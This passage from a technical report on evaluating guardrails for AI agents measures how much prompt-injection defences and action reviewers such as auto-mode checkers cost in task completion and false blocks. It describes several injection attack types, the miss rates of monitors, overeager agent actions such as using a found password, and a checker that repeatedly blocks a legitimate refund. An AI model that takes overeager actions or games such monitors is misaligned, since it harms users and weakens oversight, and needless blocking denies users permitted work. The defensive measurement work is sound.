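| Provenance checking | +0.8 | includes zero | 0% | 0% of messages |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

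No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimate, so losses of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

The apparent gain from anomaly detection is probably not real. The detector blocked one message in each of three conversations, and blocking a message changes what the agent extracts from later ones, so the agent answered from different memories with and without the detector. Differences between memory stores can change the score on their own. Sanitisation and provenance checking never blocked anything, yet accuracy on one conversation was 6 points higher with sanitisation and 9 points higher with provenance checking. That conversation had 33 factual questions, so a 9-point difference is three questions.

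An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker cut accuracy by 4.4 points, with an interval that just excluded zero. But in the runs with the reranker, GPT-4o mini both judged the memories and answered the questions, while the undefended agent answered with Gemini. This mismatch caused no failed calls or implausible numbers. Bhowmik then ran GPT-4o mini without any defence and found that changing the answer model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. That left 1.5 points for the reranker, too little to distinguish from zero.

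Bhowmik concludes that evaluators should either run a defence on the agent's own model or add an undefended run on the defence's model. For someone buying a guardrail, the checking model may be part of the product and need not match the agent's. The model that does the agent's work must still be the same with and without the guardrail.

The reranker interfered with the agent more often than its accuracy suggests. It dropped only 2.2 percent of the memories it judged (169 of 7,650), but because each question draws on ten memories, 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one. An outside annotator who didn't know how the agent had answered examined 50 of these drops, and Bhowmik decided the four that the annotator was unsure about. Only 2 of the 50 had any justification in the memory's content. Of the other 48, 22 removed a memory irrelevant to the question and 26 removed a relevant one. The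 undefended agent answered correctly and the defended one failed in only 3 of those 26 cases.

The token figures are the defence's tokens divided by the undefended agent's. Anomaly detection needs one model call per message, and the reranker needs ten per question. These calls are short, so they add few tokens. Bhowmik did not report times because the providers' rate limits would have distorted them.

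The study covers one agent model, five conversations and simple versions of each defence, so its figures may not apply to a commercial product.

### How many tasks are enough

The necessary number of tasks follows from the margin used above. Each task counts as −1 if the guardrail loses it, +1 if the guardrail gains it and 0 if the outcome is the same. When the average loss δ is small, the variance of these values is close to d, so the standard error of the average is √(d ÷ n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss at the 5 percent significance level, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

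n ≈ 7.84 × d ÷ δ²

This is a special case of a formula in Miller. For d = 0.10 and a loss of 2 percentage points, n is 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.0004, or 1,960 tasks.

| Share of tasks with different outcomes (d) | To detect a 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 4-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,920 | 980 | 245 |
| 0.10 | 7,840 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 0.20 | 15,680 | 3,920 | 980 |

You can estimate d from a small pilot. In Bhowmik's study, between 5 and 26 of the 200 factual questions had different outcomes, so d was between 0.025 and 0.13. For the reranker, 10 of the 200 differed, so d was 0.05. The simple formula then gives a margin of 3.1 points, close to the 3.2 points Bhowmik found by resampling the questions.

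Repeating each task averages out noise and so lowers d, the smallest detectable difference, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one run of each to ten reduces d from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at about 6.6, because the 198 questions are only a sample of what users might ask. The 9 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for detecting a 2-point difference are enough to compare two agents on the same 500 tasks, but not to show that the difference holds for other tasks.

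For the same reason, three runs of 97 tasks do not count as 291 tasks. Closely related tasks, such as several questions about one document, also count for less than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test, Miller found that adjusting for related tasks made the standard error three times as large. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, makes this adjustment and calculates sample sizes. It also corrects for testing many guardrails at once. Without that correction, 16 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one false finding.

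By these standards, the usual benchmarks are small. With AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks and d = 0.10, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ 97), or about 6.3 points. A true 5-point loss from a guardrail would be statistically significant only about one time in three. Even a large effect is hard to estimate precisely. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), changes to a guardrail reduced the share of legitimate tasks it blocked from 32.9 to 19.7 percent. With 76 test tasks, the interval for that 13.2-point improvement runs from 5.3 to 22.4 points.

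"No significant loss" on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail is harmless. It is more useful to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and then check whether the interval excludes anything worse. Bhowmik's result for the reranker, with an interval that extends down to −2.6 points, would satisfy someone who can accept a 3-point loss but not someone who can accept only 1 point. A benchmark also can't show whether its tasks resemble real use, which is a reason to follow it with a trial that randomly assigns real users to the guarded or unguarded agent.

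### Faults that imitate or hide a cost

More tasks will not correct a biased comparison, so someone has to read the logs of the tasks whose outcomes differ. Several faults can make a guardrail look more costly than it is:

- The grader may reject correct work. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a retraining defence, examines 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model appeared to get right. In 12 of them the defended model's answer was correct, but the grader had misread it or rejected its format.
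- The benchmark may make the task impossible. In some AgentDojo attacks, the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount of a bill. Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved these injections and relaxed some overly strict graders, and the unguarded agent's completion under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 percent.
- The agent may fail for its own reasons. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found 9 tasks that repeatedly failed with their Sanitizer in place. It had removed necessary content in only 2 of them, and in the other 7 the agent had the information and made a mistake.

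Other faults make a guardrail look cheaper than it is:

- The tasks may never trigger it. Provenance checking had no cost in Bhowmik's study because LoCoMo doesn't record where messages come from, so the defence treated them all as the user's and could not block any.
- The guardrail may stop working unnoticed. Bhowmik's earlier code treated a failed call to the checking model as approval, so an overloaded provider would have made the defence look more permissive and less costly.
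- The evaluator may leave out failed runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in one coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose an unguarded agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, while the guarded one crashes on 10 and completes 72 of the other 90. Leaving out the crashes gives 80 percent for both and hides an 8-point loss.
- The guarded agent may have an unrelated advantage. The final *SecOPD* runs allowed the defended model 32,768 tokens of text, twice as many as the undefended one, which could have let it finish tasks that the other ran out of room for.
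- The grader may accept bad work. Agent Security Bench checks only whether the agent called certain tools, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues found models that got perfect scores by calling every tool available.

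## Measuring lost task completion

A drop in the completion rate shows that a guardrail prevents an agent from completing some tasks, but not how. Evaluators need to know the cause because an administrator can restore a missing tool by changing a setting, but can't fix the problem that way if the cause is a fixed plan, which is part of the guardrail's design.

### How a guardrail loses a task

| What the guardrail does | Example | Sign in the log |
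|---|---|---|
| Removes a needed tool | A filter hides the email tool, and a shop then emails a login code | The tool is missing from the list the agent received |
| Deletes needed content | A detector discards a whole web page because of one planted sentence | The text that reached the agent lacks a detail from the tool's original result |
| Stops the run | A detector aborts after a false alarm | The last event is an abort, a refusal or an unanswered question |
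| Forbids a change of plan | The agent learns of a necessary extra step from a file | The guardrail rejects a call that was not in the plan, or the run ends normally with an action missing |

AgentDojo's tool filter causes the first kind of loss. Before the agent reads anything, the model picks the tools it predicts it will need, and the filter hides the rest. On AgentDyn, this cut GPT-4o's completion rate on benign tasks from 53.3 to 8.3 percent, because the filter usually hid tools that looked irrelevant to the request but became necessary later. Li and colleagues also found that Progent, a policy system, made small permission errors that built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. The step at which the first block occurs is therefore worth recording.

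Deleted content is harder to spot because the guardrail may not refuse anything. For example, the Minimizer that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested sometimes stripped tool calls of details the task needed. Completion of benign tasks fell from 83 to 70 percent with the Minimizer alone, and to 58 percent with the Minimizer and Sanitizer together. To find these losses, an evaluator has to log each tool call and result before and after the guardrail changes it.

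A run that ends with the agent asking a question needs its own label, separate from success and failure. Agents on AgentDyn often stopped to ask for confirmation, so they were told to finish without asking. In a real product, the user might have said yes.

When a fixed plan leaves out a necessary step, the task may fail without any refusal in the log. AgentDojo's graders detect such failures by checking the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated accounts.

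None of these signs proves that the guardrail caused the failure. To test that, the evaluator can restore the tool or the deleted text and rerun the task several times.

### AgentDojo's detector and hidden gains

In an early and much-cited example, the 2024 AgentDojo paper by Debenedetti and colleagues reports that false alarms cut GPT-4o's completion of benign tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 percent when a detector aborted the run at any alarm. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison gives an unguarded rate of 83 percent, but that figure comes from a different set of runs, and using it as the baseline would overstate the drop by 14 points.

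The averages of 69.0 and 41.5 percent apparently count each task once for every attacker goal in its section, since they match 434 and 261 of AgentDojo's 629 attack cases but no whole number of its 97 tasks. A banking task, with nine attacker goals, therefore has almost twice the weight of a messaging task, with five. Recalculating completion from the 97 tasks should give a slightly different figure.

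Later tests found similar losses on other models. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentDojo's detector on 92 AgentDojo tasks. Adding the detector to an unguarded agent reduced the number of tasks it completed from 53 to 30 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 55 to 35 with Llama 3.3 70B.

Some guardrails raise task completion for reasons unrelated to security. In the same tests, IPIGuard, which plans the order of tool calls in advance, raised the number of tasks Gemini completed from 53 to 68. The unguarded agent often stalled by asking the user for the current time, and planning the order reduced these stalls. A gain like this can hide losses. If a guardrail lets the agent finish 20 stalled tasks but makes it fail 5 others, the total still rises by 15. An evaluator should first fix the stalls in the unguarded agent, then report lost and gained tasks separately.

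### Progent's results on different tasks

Progent's rules restrict which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A language model writes them from the user's request and can update them as the agent works. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested it on three sections of AgentDojo. These are their averages over three runs, all under attack:

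| Tasks | Completion without Progent | Completion with Progent | ASR without | ASR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 19.0% | 1.9% |
| Slack (messaging) | 47.5% | 20.8% | 58.3% | 10.8% |
| Workspace (office) | 56.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On banking tasks, Progent stopped nine-tenths of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and it didn't lower task completion. On workspace tasks, it halved completion and prevented no attacks, because the agent had read the planted instructions and ignored them even without Progent.

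These figures come from one weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks per section, and there are no figures for completion without attacks. The same small model also wrote Progent's rules, so bad rules may explain much of the loss. Progent's developers used GPT-4o. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the Progent paper, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent retained its utility in tests with adaptive attacks.

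Other independent tests of Progent found both small and large losses in task completion. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Progent with their own guardrail on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini. Completion was 48.3 percent without a guardrail and 45.6 percent with Progent. (The table's caption says there was no attack, but the unguarded figure matches the paper's result under attack.) They had no reason to favor Progent, a rival system. On AgentDyn, however, Progent reduced completion under attack from 55.5 to 5.8 percent with GPT-4o and from 57.0 to 16.1 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loss in completion evidently depends heavily on the tasks and the model, so a buyer cannot rely on a single published figure.

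### CaMeL's published completion rates

CaMeL, which fixes the whole program in advance, has a published benign completion rate of 53.6 percent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote it. Later tests by designers of rival guardrails give both guarded and unguarded rates, again without attacks:

| Agent model | Tested by | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | He and colleagues | 57.6% | 38.0% |
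| Llama 3.3 70B | He and colleagues | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Li and colleagues (DRIFT) | 63.6% | about 38% |

The loss may be much smaller with a stronger model. Narisetty and colleagues cite the developers' result for OpenAI's o3 as 77 percent, compared with 84 percent unguarded, and list it as a figure under attack. A stronger model probably writes a better program in advance. The smaller loss may also be partly because the developers were testing their own system and knew how to get the best results from it.

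Measuring task completion only under attack can completely miss the tasks an agent loses because of CaMeL. On Gemini, averaged over four kinds of attack, He and colleagues measured 42.5 percent completion with CaMeL and 42.7 percent without it. The attacks disrupted the unguarded agent's work about as much as CaMeL's restrictions did. Without attacks, however, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks by a net 18 out of 92.

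Only 6 AgentDojo tasks need replanning, and that loss is three times as large. Many of the other lost tasks must therefore have been plannable in principle, but that model could not plan them within CaMeL's restrictions.

The DRIFT experiments show more directly what a fixed plan costs. DRIFT first writes a plan listing the expected tool calls and the conditions their arguments must meet. It can then enforce the plan strictly or allow changes. If changes are allowed, any call that only reads data may go ahead. For a call that changes data or contacts someone, a model judges whether it serves the user's request. If not, DRIFT asks the user, which the experiment counted as a refusal. These are the results with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo:

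| Set-up | Benign completion | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| Plan that can change, with suspicious text removed | 57.29% | 1.35% |

Allowing changes recovered three-quarters of the lost completion but let more attacks through. Removing suspicious text more than offset that increase. The strict version did about as well as the flexible one on tasks of one or two steps, but much worse on tasks of three or more. It also nearly matched the flexible version in the banking section, where Progent had no effect on completion. Banking requests often state most of what the agent has to do, which may explain both banking results.

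### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a program by following its README, a file of instructions that comes with the code. At the start, the agent can plan only to read the file, which lists three commands the user never mentioned. A guardrail that permits only what the request implies will block all three, but one that permits whatever the README contains will let anyone who can edit the file control the agent.

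Wang, Li and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and judge that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed cannot support them. They base this judgement on the defences' designs, and their table marks some of the 34 as able to support such tasks with a person's help. A favourable judgement doesn't guarantee that a defence can support these tasks either, since Progent is among the seven they consider capable.

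The AgentPI benchmark tests such tasks directly. It has 200 samples, ten for each of five task types in each of four settings (banking, travel, office work and Slack). Each task type has a matching attack.

| The agent has to | Example | What the attacker tries to change |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool the user named | Check a refund, then transfer that amount to savings | The tool |
| Fill in a value | Send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner | The amount |
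| Follow a condition | Transfer money only if the balance is above $5,000 | Whether the condition seems true |
| Work something out | Find the client who paid the most and send a rebate | The answer |
| Follow instructions it finds | Read a payment record for a termination code and cancel with it | The instructions |

They tested eight defences with GPT-4o mini as the agent. The table gives each defence's time and tokens as a percentage of the unguarded agent's, which used 4,507 input tokens and 466 output tokens:

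| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Delimiters around tool results | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Added warning in the prompt | 95% | 103% | 97% |
| Tool filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Task Shield (checks each action against the task) | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| MELON (reruns the agent's steps) | 192% | 213% | 155% |
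| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

Lightweight text-based defences such as delimiters and paraphrasing did little against attacks, but agents using them completed about as many benign tasks as unguarded agents. With Progent, completion of benign tasks fell below 30 percent.

Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that switched the tool or abused delegated instructions, but they were hardly better than no defence against attacks that used false values, conditions or calculations. A transfer of the wrong amount still uses a permitted tool, so a permission check will not stop it. A strict guardrail can therefore reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes without stopping these attacks.

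AgentPI used one small, old model and only 40 samples per task type, so its tasks are more useful for deciding what to test than its percentages are for predicting how a current agent will perform.

### Why predictable tasks flatter strict guardrails

A benchmark in which the first plan usually works gives a guardrail few chances to fail by enforcing that plan. The overall loss is a weighted average:

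Overall loss = (1 − q) × loss on predictable tasks + q × loss on tasks that need replanning

Let q be the share of tasks that need replanning. Suppose a guardrail lowers task completion by 2 points on predictable tasks and by 50 points on those that need replanning. On AgentDojo, q is 6/97, or about 6 percent, so the overall loss would be 0.94 × 2 + 0.06 × 50, or about 5 points. For a company where half the tasks need replanning, the loss would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 50, or 26 points.

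Short tasks have a similar effect. Li and colleagues report an average of 1 step for InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, 3.5 for AgentDojo and 7.1 for AgentDyn. In the DRIFT experiments, fixed plans began to underperform at three steps.

Strict policies also do better when the attack needs different tools from the user's task. Many AgentDojo tasks only read data, while the attacks send or change something, so hiding the sending tools stops the attack without interfering with the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools needed for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in only 17 percent of cases. An agent that regularly sends email needs the sending tool for its work, so a filter cannot hide it.

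An evaluator can estimate q from past runs by counting the tasks in which the agent needed a tool or action that nobody could have predicted from the request.

### Tasks that may not be safe to complete

Defenders of strict designs reply that some of these tasks cannot be done safely, so failing them is correct. He et al. make this case for what they call pure explicit delegation. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item. The agent would be doing what the user asked, so no check against the user's request could tell the attacker's item from the others. He et al. exclude such cases from the scope of their guardrail, AttriGuard, and removed 4 of 96 user tasks from their AgentDojo tests.

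They still expect a guardrail to allow some tasks that depend on outside text. In their example, a user asks an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page may legitimately determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, but it has no authority to make the agent email Carol, so the guardrail should allow the first and block the second. This still leaves the weakness AgentPI tests, because an attacker who controls the page can choose between the two permitted recipients.

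Narisetty and colleagues consider requests such as "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar". The usual compromise is to ask the user to approve the action, which lets the agent finish the task, but attackers can try to mislead the user. The researchers add that nobody yet has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

The defenders are right about the to-do list, but their argument is much weaker when outside text supplies one value or settles a choice between two harmless actions. A guardrail that blocks all tasks of this second kind prevents legitimate work. Evaluators should decide which tasks are unsafe before running the comparison, because otherwise they could explain away any failure as a justified refusal.

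Showing how much the exclusions matter also helps. With AttriGuard, the Gemini agent completed 62 of the remaining 92 tasks, or 67.4 percent. Including the four excluded tasks would put the result between 64.6 percent (62/96) and 68.8 percent (66/96), so the exclusion makes little difference here. It would matter much more for an agent used mainly to carry out to-do lists written by other people.

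### What to report

A report should give benign completion and completion under attack for each type of task, with and without the guardrail. It should also divide the tasks that were not completed into three groups:

- **Partial completion:** the agent did some of the required work. This may be useful, as when it finds the right invoice but does not pay it, or worse than nothing, as when it cancels an old booking but does not make the new one.
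- **Safe refusal:** the guardrail or agent stopped before doing any harm, left nothing half-finished and told the user what it had not done.
- **Other failure:** everything else, including runs in which the agent wrongly says it has finished.

AgentDojo's graders only record whether the agent completed the task, so an evaluator who uses them has to add labels for outcomes such as partial completion. One way to identify partial completion is to list the changes each task should make and check which happened.

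The following invented results are for 100 tasks without attacks:

| Task type | Guardrail | Completed | Partial | Safe refusal | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps known in advance (60) | Off | 48 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| | On | 46 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Next step depends on reading (30) | Off | 21 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| | On | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Fully delegated to outside text (10) | Off | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
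| | On | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Overall completion falls from 77 to 56 percent. If the company had already decided that its agent should refuse fully delegated tasks, the loss should exclude the ten tasks of that kind. Completion on the other 90 falls from 69 tasks to 55, or by 15.6 points. Almost all of that drop is in tasks that depend on reading, where the agent no longer completes 12 of the 21 it could do before. The guardrail also raises the number of half-finished tasks in that group from 4 to 8, and somebody will have to find and repair those.

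The table for runs under attack needs one more column, for whether the attacker reached their goal. Without it, a run in which the agent refuses the user's task but carries out the attacker's could look like a safe refusal.

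## Measuring wrongly blocked tool calls

Completion rates don't show how often a guardrail wrongly stops a call. The false-block rate does:

False-block rate = legitimate calls blocked ÷ legitimate calls checked

The formula is simple, but published rates often divide by something else, and the choice can change the result more than tenfold.

### The choice of denominator

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most of its commands inside a sandbox and has to ask before it acts outside, for example to reach the network. In its Auto-review mode, a second model answers these requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The denial rate is therefore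 either

7 ÷ 720 = 0.97 percent of reviewed actions, or

7 ÷ 10,000 = 0.07 percent of all actions.

The snapshot is illustrative, but it closely matches the measured approval rates of 99.1 percent for reviewed actions and 99.93 percent for all actions.

The rate for all actions depends on both the sandbox and the reviewer. If a company with a tighter sandbox sent 3,000 of its 10,000 actions to the same reviewer, and the reviewer denied the same share of them, there would be 29 denials instead of 7. A buyer can therefore estimate their own denials by multiplying the rate per reviewed action by the number of actions their set-up would send for review.

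Neither figure is strictly a false-block rate, because a denial can be correct. Some of the seven denied actions may have been dangerous, and the snapshot doesn't show which. If two were dangerous, the reviewer wrongly blocked 5 of 718 legitimate requests, or 0.70 percent.

### How small rates add up over a task

Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks a share f of legitimate calls, and a task needs n calls that the guardrail checks. Each call gets through with probability 1 − f, so all of them get through with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the task meets at least one false block is

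1 − (1 − f)^n

Anthropic reports a 0.4 percent rate of wrongly blocked calls for Claude Code's auto mode. At that rate, about 18 percent of tasks with 50 checked calls would have at least one call wrongly blocked (1 − 0.996^50), assuming errors are independent.

| False-block rate per call | 10 checked calls | 50 checked calls | 200 checked calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
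| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |

The formula assumes that false blocks are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, because an agent that needs one unusual command often needs several like it. Clustering concentrates the blocks in fewer tasks and makes those tasks harder to finish. For Bhowmik's memory reranker, the formula predicts that 20 percent of questions lose at least one memory, but only 14.9 percent did. An evaluator with complete logs should count the affected tasks directly and use the formula only to predict the effect on longer or shorter tasks.

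### When a test finds no false blocks

AgentRedGuard, the small detector in *AgentRedBench*, flagged none of 110 harmless tool results taken from realistic runs. That does not establish a false-block rate of zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false blocks in n items is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 110 items, it gives 2.7 percent, so the test can't rule out a true rate that high. AgentRedGuard checks tool results instead of calls, but false blocks compound in the same way. At a rate of 2.7 percent, an agent that reads 50 results during a task would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one false block, even though the detector had a perfect score on the test.

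In a second test, AgentRedGuard flagged one of 404 artificially generated harmless results. That suggests a rate nearer 0.25 percent, which would affect about 12 percent of such tasks. However, the realistic results are a better guide to false alarms in actual use.

Even this small sample is large enough to identify a much worse detector. ProtectAI's detector flagged 15 of the same 110 results (13.6 percent), and the difference between 0 and 15 is far too large to be chance.

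If a task involves 50 checks and a buyer wants at most 5 percent of such tasks to have a false block, the guardrail needs a false-block rate of about 0.1 percent per check. By the rule of three, showing this requires testing about 3,000 varied legitimate items without a single false block.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a guardrail with a very low false-block rate may be wrong most of the times it blocks a call, because legitimate calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) demonstrates this for systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent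 then produces about 100 false alarms a day, so even if the system catches both intrusions, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Improving detection hardly helps, because there are so few intrusions to detect. Axelsson expected operators to learn to ignore such a system long before its false alarms became too numerous to investigate.

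For an agent guardrail, let p be the share of checked calls that are dangerous and c the share of those that the guardrail catches, which is one minus the miss rate. Then

Share of blocks that are correct = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose one call in 10,000 is dangerous, and take auto mode's published catch rate of 83 percent and false-block rate of 0.4 percent. In 10,000 calls there are on average 0.83 correct blocks and 40 false ones, so about 2 percent of blocks are correct. The frequency of dangerous calls is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

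| Dangerous calls | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |

Attacks usually make up a far larger share of benchmarks than of real traffic, which inflates a guardrail's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post from Mozilla.ai, reports two tests of a detector from the company Deepset. Its precision was 64 percent when the attacks were hidden in emails and 78 percent when they were hidden in tables. The detector caught essentially all the attacks in both tests, and both used the same 11,248 harmless prompts. Precision was higher in the table test because it had twice as many attacks. The precision figures imply that the detector flagged about 56 percent of the harmless prompts in each test. At that rate, if only one text in 10,000 contained an attack,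 about 1 alarm in 5,600 would be correct.

A low share of correct blocks is less damaging for a guardrail than for Axelsson's alarm system, because the guardrail enforces its decisions even if nobody believes them. A low share matters more when a person has to deal with each block.

### The two stages of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, shows how a designer can exchange false blocks for misses. For each call it checks, a language model first gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If this fast filter flags the call, the same model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides. Anthropic published the error rates of the filter alone and of the two stages together:

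| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find.

The reasoning stage checks only calls that the filter has already flagged, so it can release calls but can't add false blocks or catch what the filter missed. Going by the published rates, it released about 95 percent of the legitimate calls that the filter had flagged, along with about 11 percent of the overeager actions. Without this stage, auto mode would be unusable for long tasks, because a false-block rate of 8.5 percent would wrongly block at least one call in almost every task with 50 checked calls.

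The miss rate is much less certain than the false-block rate. The model missed nine of 52 actions, or 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent. No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6 percent, so that figure may be an average over repeated runs. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. It excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the model to catch.

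In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

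A checker can wrongly block tool calls when it has too little information about what the user wanted. Anthropic tested a version that received only the agent's calls, not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Trębacz and colleagues report lower miss rates for OpenAI's Auto-review, which let through 9.7 percent of overeager actions and 0.7 percent of prompt injections. However, their test cases were synthetic, so these rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17 percent on real actions. The injection figure also covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the miss rate rises to 9.8 percent, although the researchers often agreed that the cases Auto-review let through were not serious enough to block.

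### Which calls the 0.4 percent covers

In auto mode, fixed rules let Claude Code read files and make edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can review and undo later, so most actions never reach the checking model. The actions that reach it include shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the computer.

Anthropic says its 10,000 test items are real tool calls by its own employees, but doesn't say whether they include calls that the fixed rules allow automatically. This greatly affects the estimated chance of a false block during a whole task. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and the model checks 10 of them. If the 0.4 percent false-block rate applies to checked calls only, about 4 percent of tasks meet a false block. If it applies to all calls, about 18 percent do, and the rate among checked calls is 2 percent. The published table compares the model's two stages, which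 suggests that the rate applies to checked calls only, but a buyer should confirm this with Anthropic.

The rate also depends on the employees' work. Programmers at an AI company probably give their agents a different mix of tasks than a hospital's IT department does. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was deliberately ambiguous. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of that paper, gives false-block rates of 9.2 percent on low-risk tasks and 34.8 percent on high-risk ones. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's because the sample consists of hard cases that would be rare in ordinary programming. They suggest that an agent that regularly works on shared servers will run into far more false blocks than one that edits and tests code.

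The same test shows a drawback of leaving some calls unchecked to avoid false blocks. According to BestHub, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits that never reached the model, so it could not stop the unsafe ones. A miss rate for the model alone does not count those unsafe edits.

### Three checkers on one agent

*TACT-Bench* allows a fairer comparison because it tests different checkers on the same agent and tasks. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and handles customer service for an imaginary shop. The checkers examine each call that would change something, such as a refund. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules based on the shop's policy and never reads the conversation. Policy-Guard is a language model that reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for each tool. The third checker is Policy-Guard without the checklist.

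The benchmark has 207 conversations with honest customers. It counts a false block when a checker stops a call that the task authorises and never approves it later in the conversation. The last column shows conversations with manipulative customers in which the agent did something forbidden or failed to reach the correct outcome:

| Checker | Honest conversations with any block | Honest conversations with a false block | Failures with manipulative customers |
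|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 28.2% |
| Tool-Guard | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Policy-Guard without checklist | 4.8% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Policy-Guard | 15.5% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

These figures are shares of conversations, not calls, so they can't be compared with auto mode's 0.4 percent. The agent makes only about one checked call per conversation. At a similar rate per call, a long coding task would be much more likely to have at least one call wrongly blocked, as the compounding formula shows.

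Policy-Guard's extra false blocks added little security on this agent. Each percentage in the last column comes from about 150 conversations, and the agent had only five fewer failures with Policy-Guard than with no checker. On weaker agents, both Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard prevented many more failures.

One of the false blocks involved a customer entitled to a refund without returning the item. The shop's back office had already approved the refund, and the approval was on the customer's record. The agent confirmed the customer's identity, read out the details, got a clear yes and requested the refund. Policy-Guard blocked the tool call three times because it required separate proof that someone had reviewed the claim, although the recorded approval counted as that proof under the shop's policy. The agent eventually passed the customer to a human.

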